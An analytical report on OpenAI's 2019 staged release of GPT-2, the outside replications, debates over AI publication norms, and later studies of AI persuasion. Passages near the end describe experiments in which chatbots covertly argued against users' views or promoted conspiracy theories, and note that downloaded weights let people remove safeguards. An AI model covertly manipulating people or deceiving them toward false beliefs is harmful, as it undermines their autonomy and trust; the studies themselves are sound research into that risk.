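OpenAI's best-known reason was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and by consulting security experts and defence and intelligence officials. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three groups. The first had little skill and few resources, and might just be curious. The second could program well enough to build a tool for spam or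 fake news. The third and most capable were well-funded organisations with long-term aims, such as groups of hackers working for a state.

OpenAI found people on the forums discussing misuse, mostly soon after the February headlines, and a few explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing code to use GPT-2 for spam or phishing. This is decent evidence about the first two groups, whose members tend to discuss their projects where others can read them, and it lowered OpenAI's estimate of the immediate threat from them.

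The lack of observed misuse was hardly any evidence about the most capable group. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that such organisations are very hard to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Successful misuse could also have gone unnoticed, since readers in the Cornell study did not suspect a machine and the available detectors were unreliable on short or specialised texts.

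The monitoring also covered only the smaller versions of GPT-2, although OpenAI was deciding whether to release the largest. The public didn't have the largest version until November, and the 774-million-parameter version had been available for less than three months by then. If nobody was using the smaller versions for spam, that might have been because only the largest was good enough, or because no version was yet worth the effort. Solaiman and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, at least for the near term, because getting convincing messages from a language model still took a lot of human supervision. They expected that to change once somebody offered an easy public interface for producing text in bulk.

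## How other researchers and companies answered the GPT-2 decision

Staged release could work only while every other group able to build a model like the largest GPT-2 also chose not to publish one. OpenAI could decide when to publish its own models, but it could not stop others from publishing equivalents, and a single public copy would give everyone access.

Many groups could build a model like GPT-2, and no one had authority over all of them. Shevlane points out that the papers at ICML in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers had only academic authors. University departments, unlike companies, have little power to forbid their staff to publish a model. AI research also advances in small steps, so most of what a group needs to copy a new model is already in print. Researchers build careers by publishing, especially on widely discussed subjects, and OpenAI's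 warning about GPT-2 gave them a new question to write papers on.

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, estimated the cost of the computing needed to replicate it (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard, 2019). The first GPT had taken a month to train on 8 GPUs, the graphics chips many laboratories used to train models. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would take 80 GPUs for a month, or about $50,000 in rented machines. Trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a computer to hold them for about $20,000. Howard expected the first successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

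### "Perfectly ordinary" research

Many researchers thought OpenAI had presented ordinary work as a danger in order to get attention. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made this case in a blog post that Zeus News carries. Much of the field's effort already went into training big language models and adapting them to other tasks, and Google's BERT was a famous example. Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work, but that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce something similar within a month or two, in which case withholding it would achieve nothing. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* quotes a tweet by Lipton calling the research "perfectly ordinary".

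Others were harsher. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. In a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Lipton found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were really alarmed. He had considered the risk real since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to push immature work into the news.

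GPT-2's improvement over earlier models was small on one test and large on another. Researchers score language models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One critic quoted by Shevlane mocked OpenAI because GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8. The gap was much larger on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to use the wider context of a passage to predict a word. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* gives the previous best as 99, GPT-2's score as 8.6 and human performance as roughly 1 to 2. LAMBADA seems the more relevant test, since OpenAI was worried about long, coherent passages. The critics were right that the method was not new, but the result could still matter. Howard argued that people take a risk seriously only once somebody has shown what is possible.

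OpenAI had already responded to the charge of futility in February by saying it hoped to gain some time for discussion. When a reader pointed this out to Lipton, he replied that OpenAI had tried to answer the objection but had not done so convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was a poor way to start a serious debate. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported in August that, despite the charge of publicity, OpenAI still called the decision an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research.

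Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, admitted in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that outsiders could not determine OpenAI's motives. Lowe noted that press coverage probably brings a non-profit more donations. Lowe trusted the people involved, but thought the questions they had raised deserved an answer even if they had acted out of greed. Shevlane describes a difficulty for any laboratory in OpenAI's position. To justify withholding a model, the laboratory has to say that the model can do something new, and other researchers hear that as a claim for scientific credit. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit.

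### Journalists first, and results that nobody could check

Critics also complained about who had seen the model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, tweeted that journalists had been shown the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to critics on Twitter that part of the idea was to work out better approaches together, including how to assess such risks and who should do it. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls "Robin", later explained more fully that AI researchers could help a lot with detecting machine-written text but had no idea how somebody might use a model to topple a government, whereas disinformation experts did. That is a good reason to involve people outside AI research, but it does not explain why reporters could try the model when researchers working on defences could not.

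The most scientifically serious objection was that other researchers could not reproduce the results. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 in an academic paper, but *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) observed that nobody could verify the published results without the weights and data. Several critics thought the benefit of letting others test OpenAI's claims outweighed any risk. Lowe partly defended OpenAI because it had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each selected sample took. Lowe had seldom seen other papers do this, and thought that these disclosures, together with the code, met the field's usual standard.

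OpenAI's own remedy was its research partnerships. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power at an excessive disadvantage. OpenAI had four partners by August, which left nearly everyone else waiting. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that open release lets the whole field find out what a model can do, but that "it's too late" if the field then finds that people can misuse it.

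### Grover, May 2019

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, were the first outside OpenAI to build a model as large as the full GPT-2. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) started in April and introduced the model, Grover, in late May in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They designed it to write fake news and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Grover used the same architecture as GPT-2 and came in three sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Training the largest version took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks, and cost about $35,000.

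GPT-2 continued whatever text it was given, but a Grover user could specify a headline, website, date and authors, and Grover would write a matching article. The researchers took articles from known propaganda sites and had Grover write new ones from the same details. Paid readers rated the originals 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions 2.42. Grover did less well at imitating reputable news.

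The researchers then trained a copy of Grover as a detector, using 5,000 human articles and 5,000 written by Grover. It told them apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. They concluded that releasing strong generators helps people defend against them. However, the test favoured the defender, because half the articles were machine-written and the detector was nearly identical to the generator, having started from a version of Grover saved shortly before the end of training. Still, Rowan Zellers, the lead author, reported 96% accuracy on GPT-2's articles, which the detector had never seen in training.

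The team published its training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. It did not post the largest generator online but emailed it to researchers who asked. Zellers told Shevlane that vetting meant looking up the applicant's name on Google, and that an educational email address perhaps helped. By the time The Gradient published *Why We Released Grover*, he had sent the largest generator to more than 30 research teams. The team made it public in September, reasoning that other large models were already available.

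Zellers had wanted to study GPT-2. According to him, OpenAI offered only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, with no weights and no way to change how the model picked its words, so his group built its own model, Grover. He argued in The Gradient that a serious adversary could easily pay for a bigger model, and that defenders needed the weights to prepare. This is a fair point about governments and other rich adversaries, but withholding a model mainly hinders people who cannot afford to train one. Zellers was also unhappy with his own arrangement, because his team had made up the rules alone and the next group might choose different ones.

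Solaiman and colleagues write that Grover's researchers discussed their findings with people at OpenAI, while Shevlane says the team did not communicate with OpenAI before the initial release. Both accounts can be true if the discussions took place after that release.

### Connor Leahy's model, June 2019

About a week later, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) promised to publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never used TPUs or this type of model before. The project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He had already published a model slightly larger than the 345-million-parameter version OpenAI had released in May.

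Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him, since he thought it was "much cooler to do something scary". He emailed OpenAI when he posted his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. They told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had said in its February post, including how Russia had used disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. He came away friendlier towards OpenAI but still inclined to publish.

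Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. He was mainly concerned with whether researchers would get used to respecting one another's caution before anyone built something truly dangerous, and did not think that releasing Leahy's model would do much harm. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

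Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's, with a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA where GPT-2 scored 8.63. It had seemed stronger because he had made mistakes in his evaluation, and he now doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still thought that publishing it could save someone else some computing and would undermine his message. The episode shows that an argument about norms could persuade someone with no ties to OpenAI, although in this case following the norm meant withholding only a weak model. Leahy later helped to found EleutherAI, a group that published large language models openly.

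### OpenGPT-2, August 2019

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the largest GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had not yet released. They put their model's weights online on August 22, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. Their model generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter one. For the first time, anyone could download a model roughly as good as the largest GPT-2.

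Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that training the model once would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, which matches Howard's guess from February. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, because the students trained ten models with different settings and data. The first was the best. Their post originally included the $500,000 figure, but they removed it after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one model for less than $10,000.

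The students had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI did not give them access. They argued that if two people with no experience of language modelling could copy it, so could many others, and that large models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text. They adapted their program from code published by the Grover team, which had at first held back its own largest generator. That code helped them release a GPT-2 equivalent before OpenAI was ready to release the original.

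Solaiman and colleagues complain that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. The Brown students had emailed GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions and received no answer. The students did not contact OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish, but OpenAI would at least have learned that the project existed if it had replied to their emails.

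The Brown graduate students also published their training data, OpenWebText, which stayed in use longer than their model. They had made it by recreating OpenAI's collection of web pages from links on Reddit. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, it was the most downloaded dataset on the website of Hugging Face, an AI company, in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Facebook also used it to develop RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI based its own GPT-2 detector in November 2019.

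### CTRL, September 2019

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Like Grover, it gave users more control than GPT-2 did. They could, for example, request text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Some researchers had called GPT-2 harmless because it was hard to steer, and CTRL weakened that argument. Salesforce put the weights online under a permissive licence and asked users not to use them for violence, hate or other listed harms. Its researchers acknowledged that this request had no legal force.

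The researchers thanked Google staff for help with the TPUs. A companion paper by three of them estimated costs for other models. It put the training of GPT-2 at $250,000, far above the replicators' figures, and the adaptation of BERT to a question-answering task at only $3. The three researchers argued from this difference that a model's effects depend on what thousands of later users do with it, so its builders should not be the main target of governance. Robin, at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because few can afford to train a model, a laboratory that gives away the weights gives up its one chance to influence how people use it. Robin's argument seems stronger where few groups can pay for training, which was hardly true of a model the size of GPT-2 by September 2019.

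Salesforce also argued that the release was good for reproducibility and for research into defences, and that scientists cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Shevlane calls this last argument circular because the researchers used it to excuse their own lack of restraint.

The Salesforce researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team, but they consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and other non-profits. They wrote that this brought a broad set of society's values into the decision. Shevlane found that the consultation was much narrower. Staff at the Partnership supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might regret publication a year later. Salesforce answered them privately with its own ethics team and sent back a summary of its conclusions. It told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's member organisations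 took no part, and its staff did not recommend release. The exercise may have helped the researchers think, but outsiders could not judge their reasoning.

### Why Google and NVIDIA made replication easier

All four projects trained their models on Google's cloud computing service, and Google had a commercial reason to help. Programmers have to adapt the code for a very large model to a particular kind of chip, so if the first public copies of GPT-2 ran on Google's chips, called TPUs, anyone who wanted to build on them would find it easiest to rent TPUs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for the chips, because for a time training such a model on anything else took much more programming.

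Leahy's experience fits this account. He had nearly given up when the team that ran Google's free computing programme asked for his opinion of the hardware. He mentioned that copying GPT-2 would take a full "pod", a large cluster of TPUs, and they offered him one. After his announcement attracted attention, the same team helped the Brown students but asked them to publish quietly. According to Gokaslan, the team did not want headlines about Google handing out "dangerous compute". The students wrote in their post that Google's help did not mean it endorsed their views. The evidence on Google's motive comes from people who received its help, and Google may also have simply wanted to support research.

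In August, NVIDIA announced Megatron, a language model of 8.3 billion parameters. It followed OpenAI's example in withholding the weights, but it published the code, which splits the training of a huge model across many GPUs. "Cameron", Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, said that NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA did not need to release them to benefit commercially, because it sells GPUs and gains when customers train their own models. Its research chief later said that some of its research is meant to create demand for its products. The published code also made it easier for others to train the kind of model OpenAI had withheld, and Gokaslan thought that a high school student with enough money could use it to train a GPT-2.

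### The companies that held models back

Some companies waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was then building a conversational AI product and committed to open research, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon. AI21, an Israeli company, thought that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. In June, researchers at Facebook and Harvard used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to study the detection of machine-written text but did not release the model.

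The largest companies also held back models that had nothing to do with OpenAI's schedule, or that they announced when it was over:

- In July 2019 Facebook kept back the program for Pluribus, which played poker better than professionals, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online.
- Microsoft published the chatbot model DialoGPT in November 2019 without a small piece of code needed to produce replies. Replacements were easy to find, and one of its creators linked to some.
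- In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot model with 2.6 billion parameters, but not its weights. It said that it was still working on safety and bias and was weighing the risks and benefits of a release.
- A month later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, and kept the weights. Cameron attributed this to worries about text generation.

Shevlane classes these decisions as based on risk, but the evidence varies. Google gave its reason publicly. For Turing-NLG, the only evidence is a statement from someone at OpenAI, which had an interest in seeing the policy spread, and a company could equally want to keep a model of that size from its competitors. Shevlane asked to interview the researchers behind these projects but did not get the interviews. Companies did have the means to hold a model back, since they could overrule researchers and employed lawyers, press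 officers and ethics staff who were likely to worry about a release.

### Four to seven months

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, based on the estimated delay of four to seven months. Four months fits somebody who persuaded the Grover team to email its largest generator in June. OpenGPT-2 was available to everyone after just over six months, and CTRL and the full Grover after seven. The delay from February was longer than the month or two that Lipton had predicted. But Lipton was nearly right about the difficulty, since the Grover team needed only about two months once it started.

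The estimate applies to people who could only download a model. Anyone with about $50,000 and some skill could have built one sooner, and neither requirement would have been much of an obstacle for a government. The policy also provoked some opposition. Zellers and the Brown students built their models partly because they could not get access to OpenAI's, and the secrecy drew Leahy to his. Giving more researchers access might have lengthened the delay, although each extra copy would have increased the risk of a leak.

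Contact with other groups might also have helped. Leahy was the only one of the four to discuss his plans with OpenAI before deciding, and the only one who never published his largest model. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case and Shlegeris, not OpenAI, persuaded him. Solaiman and colleagues still recommended that laboratories find ways to discuss unpublished work with one another, because the effect of one group's decision often depends on what the others do. Such discussions might not have been enough for GPT-2. Gokaslan thought it a poor candidate for staged release because it was too cheap to copy, and an agreement among the main laboratories would not have covered two students with free computing.

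## The argument over whether withholding research reduces misuse

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute drew on computer security. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from that field, and the teams that published rival models cited the same field to argue for openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

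Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons from publishing software flaws apply to AI research. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that increases the risk of misuse could still be worth publishing.

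### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what an attacker would know if the researchers published nothing. Someone who could make the same discovery alone, or get it from other attackers, gains little from a paper. They then consider whether the attacker can use the published work, which depends on whether attackers read and understand research and on how much money, skill and equipment they still need. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may show how to evade it.

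Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what researchers release. A new scientific idea helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, whereas code and model weights help people with less skill or money. A laboratory should therefore compare several ways of releasing its work, not just decide whether to publish.

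Many of OpenAI's critics argued that somebody else would soon publish a similar model. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave this out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is reasonable, because if every group publishes on the grounds that the others will, restraint never starts. But by answering that question, a laboratory learns only which rule would be good for the field, not what its own restraint will achieve while others ignore the rule. In 2019, a public equivalent of the largest GPT-2 appeared in just over six months.

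Defenders, too, benefit from a paper only if it tells them something they did not already know. It may give them a technical insight or warn them of a danger, but the warning adds nothing if the misuse was already obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people start working on a defence because of the paper, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to put in place.

Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate an expensive defence with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering research favours attackers even more, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

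The framework lists conditions without weighting them, so two people can agree on every condition and still reach different overall conclusions. It is most useful for comparing cases.

### A software flaw and a text generator

The table compares a flaw in a widely used program with a text generator such as GPT-2. It follows Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions and adds some details from 2019.

| Condition | Flaw in a widely used program | Text generator such as GPT-2 |
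|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it without publication? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments probably could; few others outside AI research would have the original idea, though more could rebuild a model from a paper |
| What else do attackers need? | Sometimes very little, once code that exploits the flaw is public | With the weights, a suitable computer and a way to reach readers; without them, also the money and skill to train a model |
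| Is there a full remedy? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | No; detectors catch only some of the text |
| Who has to act? | The maker, whose updates often install automatically | Websites and individual readers |
| How can attackers respond? | By looking for another flaw | By adjusting the text until the detector misses it |

Once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, most of these conditions favour publishing the software flaw. The text generator differs mainly in what defenders can do. AI systems often imitate people, so their misuse exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Some researchers suggested warning the public about machine-written text,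 but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true things.

A detector is the nearest equivalent of a patch, but attackers can adapt to it. The Grover team ran its model's fake articles through its own detector and kept the ones that passed. The detector was worse at recognising these until the team trained it on many of them. The risk of such filtering is one reason not to release detectors freely. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch faked voices, for example, a company might have to monitor ordinary telephone calls, and it would wrongly flag some of them.

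The argument is less convincing about who needs publication to defend against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that companies like Facebook employ many AI researchers and could probably discover the relevant methods themselves. But university researchers who studied the dangers of GPT-2 had far less computing power and needed access to a large model.

### Three beliefs and five questions

Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to explain why people in the same field disagreed so strongly. Some treat openness as a fundamental value and would reject any restriction. More often, Whittlestone and Ovadya thought, people differ in what they believe about:

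- **risk**, including how much harm misuse could do, and how much harm secrecy could do by leaving control of AI to a few rich groups and countries;
- **efficacy**, meaning whether withholding work prevents misuse or whether another group will publish it anyway;
- **future needs**, meaning whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, in which case the field should develop its rules early.

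In the dispute over GPT-2, Zachary Lipton mainly questioned whether withholding the model would reduce misuse, while Buck Shlegeris persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish by arguing from future needs. Both could have been right, because withholding GPT-2 might have been futile in itself and still good practice for later models. In 2019, researchers could gather evidence about risk and efficacy but could only guess about future needs.

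Whittlestone and Ovadya also thought that "open or closed" was too crude a choice. A laboratory can separately decide what to release, when, and to whom. They wanted the field to answer five questions:

1. What types of release are possible?
2. When should researchers use each type?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

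OpenAI took advice on GPT-2 but largely answered these questions itself. Biology and computer security already had institutions to handle such questions, including specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that AI researchers might also assess risk before starting a project, as medical researchers do when they apply to an ethics board. They conceded that this is difficult in AI, where a project often develops a general ability with many possible uses.

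### Crootof's case for norms

In October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the field should agree in advance on principles for publication decisions. Researchers who withhold work can always publish it later, but they cannot undo publication or foresee every misuse. That alone would be a reason to withhold nearly everything. Because doing so would deprive people of useful technology, somebody has to weigh the benefits against the risks. Crootof expected political and commercial incentives to bias that judgement towards immediate, concrete benefits and away from risks that are distant or spread over many people. Principles written beforehand would leave less room for self-interest, whether conscious or not.

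Crootof thought the precedent mattered whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. OpenAI had looked mainly at deliberate misuse and bias. Crootof wanted researchers to consider accidents and gradual damage to institutions as well, and to ask whether a harm is reversible and whether its victims would find out who caused it. Crootof also wanted them to weigh what people lose when research stays unpublished. Crootof left open who should decide, but suggested that different bodies might judge different kinds of harm.

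The proposed incentives ranged from questions in peer review to conditions on research grants and legal liability for harm. Crootof expected only partial compliance, as with all norms, but thought the habit of considering risks would be an advance in itself. That hope is reasonable for research in general, but partial compliance achieves much less when many groups can build the same model, as the copies of GPT-2 had shown.

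### Safety as a pretext

Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that companies might use safety as a pretext for secrecy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), based partly on two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, favours stricter norms but also discusses this kind of abuse. If researchers discovered a danger in a model, people with a financial interest in it could have the findings withheld and call that a responsible release strategy. Reviewers could also exaggerate the dangers of work by people from marginalised groups to keep it from being published.

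The institute proposed several safeguards. A publisher would keep a public list of the papers it had rejected, with its reasons. Anyone who wanted a published paper removed would have to justify the request in detail. Researchers who suspected discrimination could appeal to a second committee, and an outside body could reopen the case.

It also suggested a way to score risk. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for the risk's seriousness, and add up the results. For example, a risk with weight 4 and likelihood 3 and another with weight 2 and likelihood 5 would total 22. If the reviewers' average total passed a fixed limit, the publisher could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or set stricter conditions. A fixed limit makes arbitrary decisions harder. But every additional risk raises the total, so a reviewer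 with a longer list will score the same paper higher.

These safeguards suit journals and conferences. They would not help when a company keeps a model to itself, because there is no rejection to appeal. A public list of papers rejected as dangerous could also help people find that research, particularly when the papers are already online as preprints.

The institute considered whether strict norms would drive risky work into a "black market", where it would escape scrutiny. It thought this unlikely because researchers need recognised publications for their careers. However, the Brown students did not need a journal or conference to release their copy of GPT-2.

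Much like Brundage and colleagues, Crootof thought companies should publicly give their reasons for withholding research, so that others could criticise any that failed "the laugh test". Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures, so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves. Crootof's test would expose absurd excuses, but someone independent would have to examine the withheld model to judge whether a plausible danger was real.

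### What machine-learning researchers thought

The best evidence on wider opinion among AI researchers is a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Between September 16 and October 13, 2019, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

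Of all respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey described such review as a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. A researcher could support that without accepting that anyone should have the power to stop a paper.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent saw three parts, chosen at random, and picked one of six answers, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Among those asked, 84% said a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed account of their methods, but should be encouraged,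 not required, to share code, training data and models. The answers of university and company researchers did not differ significantly.

When OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the weights, it did not, by this standard, break a rule that most respondents held. But the other 78% did not all favour withholding models, since most respondents supported sharing every part of research in general.

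The survey's response rate was 17%, so its percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat lower scores on a common measure of citations, although Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias overall. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review. If they were also more likely to respond, the 59% figure is too high. But the survey also covered immigration and forecasts of AI progress, so publication norms were probably not what attracted most respondents.

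Respondents most trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, with average scores above 2 out of 3. They trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the other companies on the list. The question did not mention publication, but the answers suggest that an independent scientific body would have had more support to decide what to publish than a company judging its own work.

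### How persuasive the models became

In 2019 OpenAI feared that people might use language models like GPT-2 for misleading news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing. By 2026 models far more capable than GPT-2 were widely available. Researchers had tested part of OpenAI's forecast by studying whether AI could change people's political views, but those experiments did not cover spam or phishing.

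Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a short conversation with a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

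*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

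AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had practised against the AI. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they received.

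The main fear in 2019 was deception, which is different from giving people arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deception directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory. A later correction reversed the effect.

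Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These protections are reliable only while a company controls the model, since people who download the weights can remove them.

### Why ability did not become influence

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them and then convince them. In most persuasion experiments, researchers ensure the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both steps when they compared the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

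In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

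This is strong evidence that survey experiments overstate the effect a biased chatbot would have in everyday use. It is less relevant to fake news sites and fake accounts, whose operators can raise the subject themselves.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly to have a lasting effect.

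Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI influence in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did badly, even compared with the polls. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied. The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect how people vote and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The response rate is more informative, since it shows how few people choose to have the kind of conversation that persuades people in experiments.

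### What influence operations achieved

OpenAI publishes reports on covert political campaigns whose operators used its models. For years these campaigns achieved little. Tadepalli notes that none of the five campaigns in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6.

Two of OpenAI's reports from the summer of 2026 fit that pattern. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. According to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI saw little or no real-world effect. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a fake research institute with an elaborate website and a relatively small audience.

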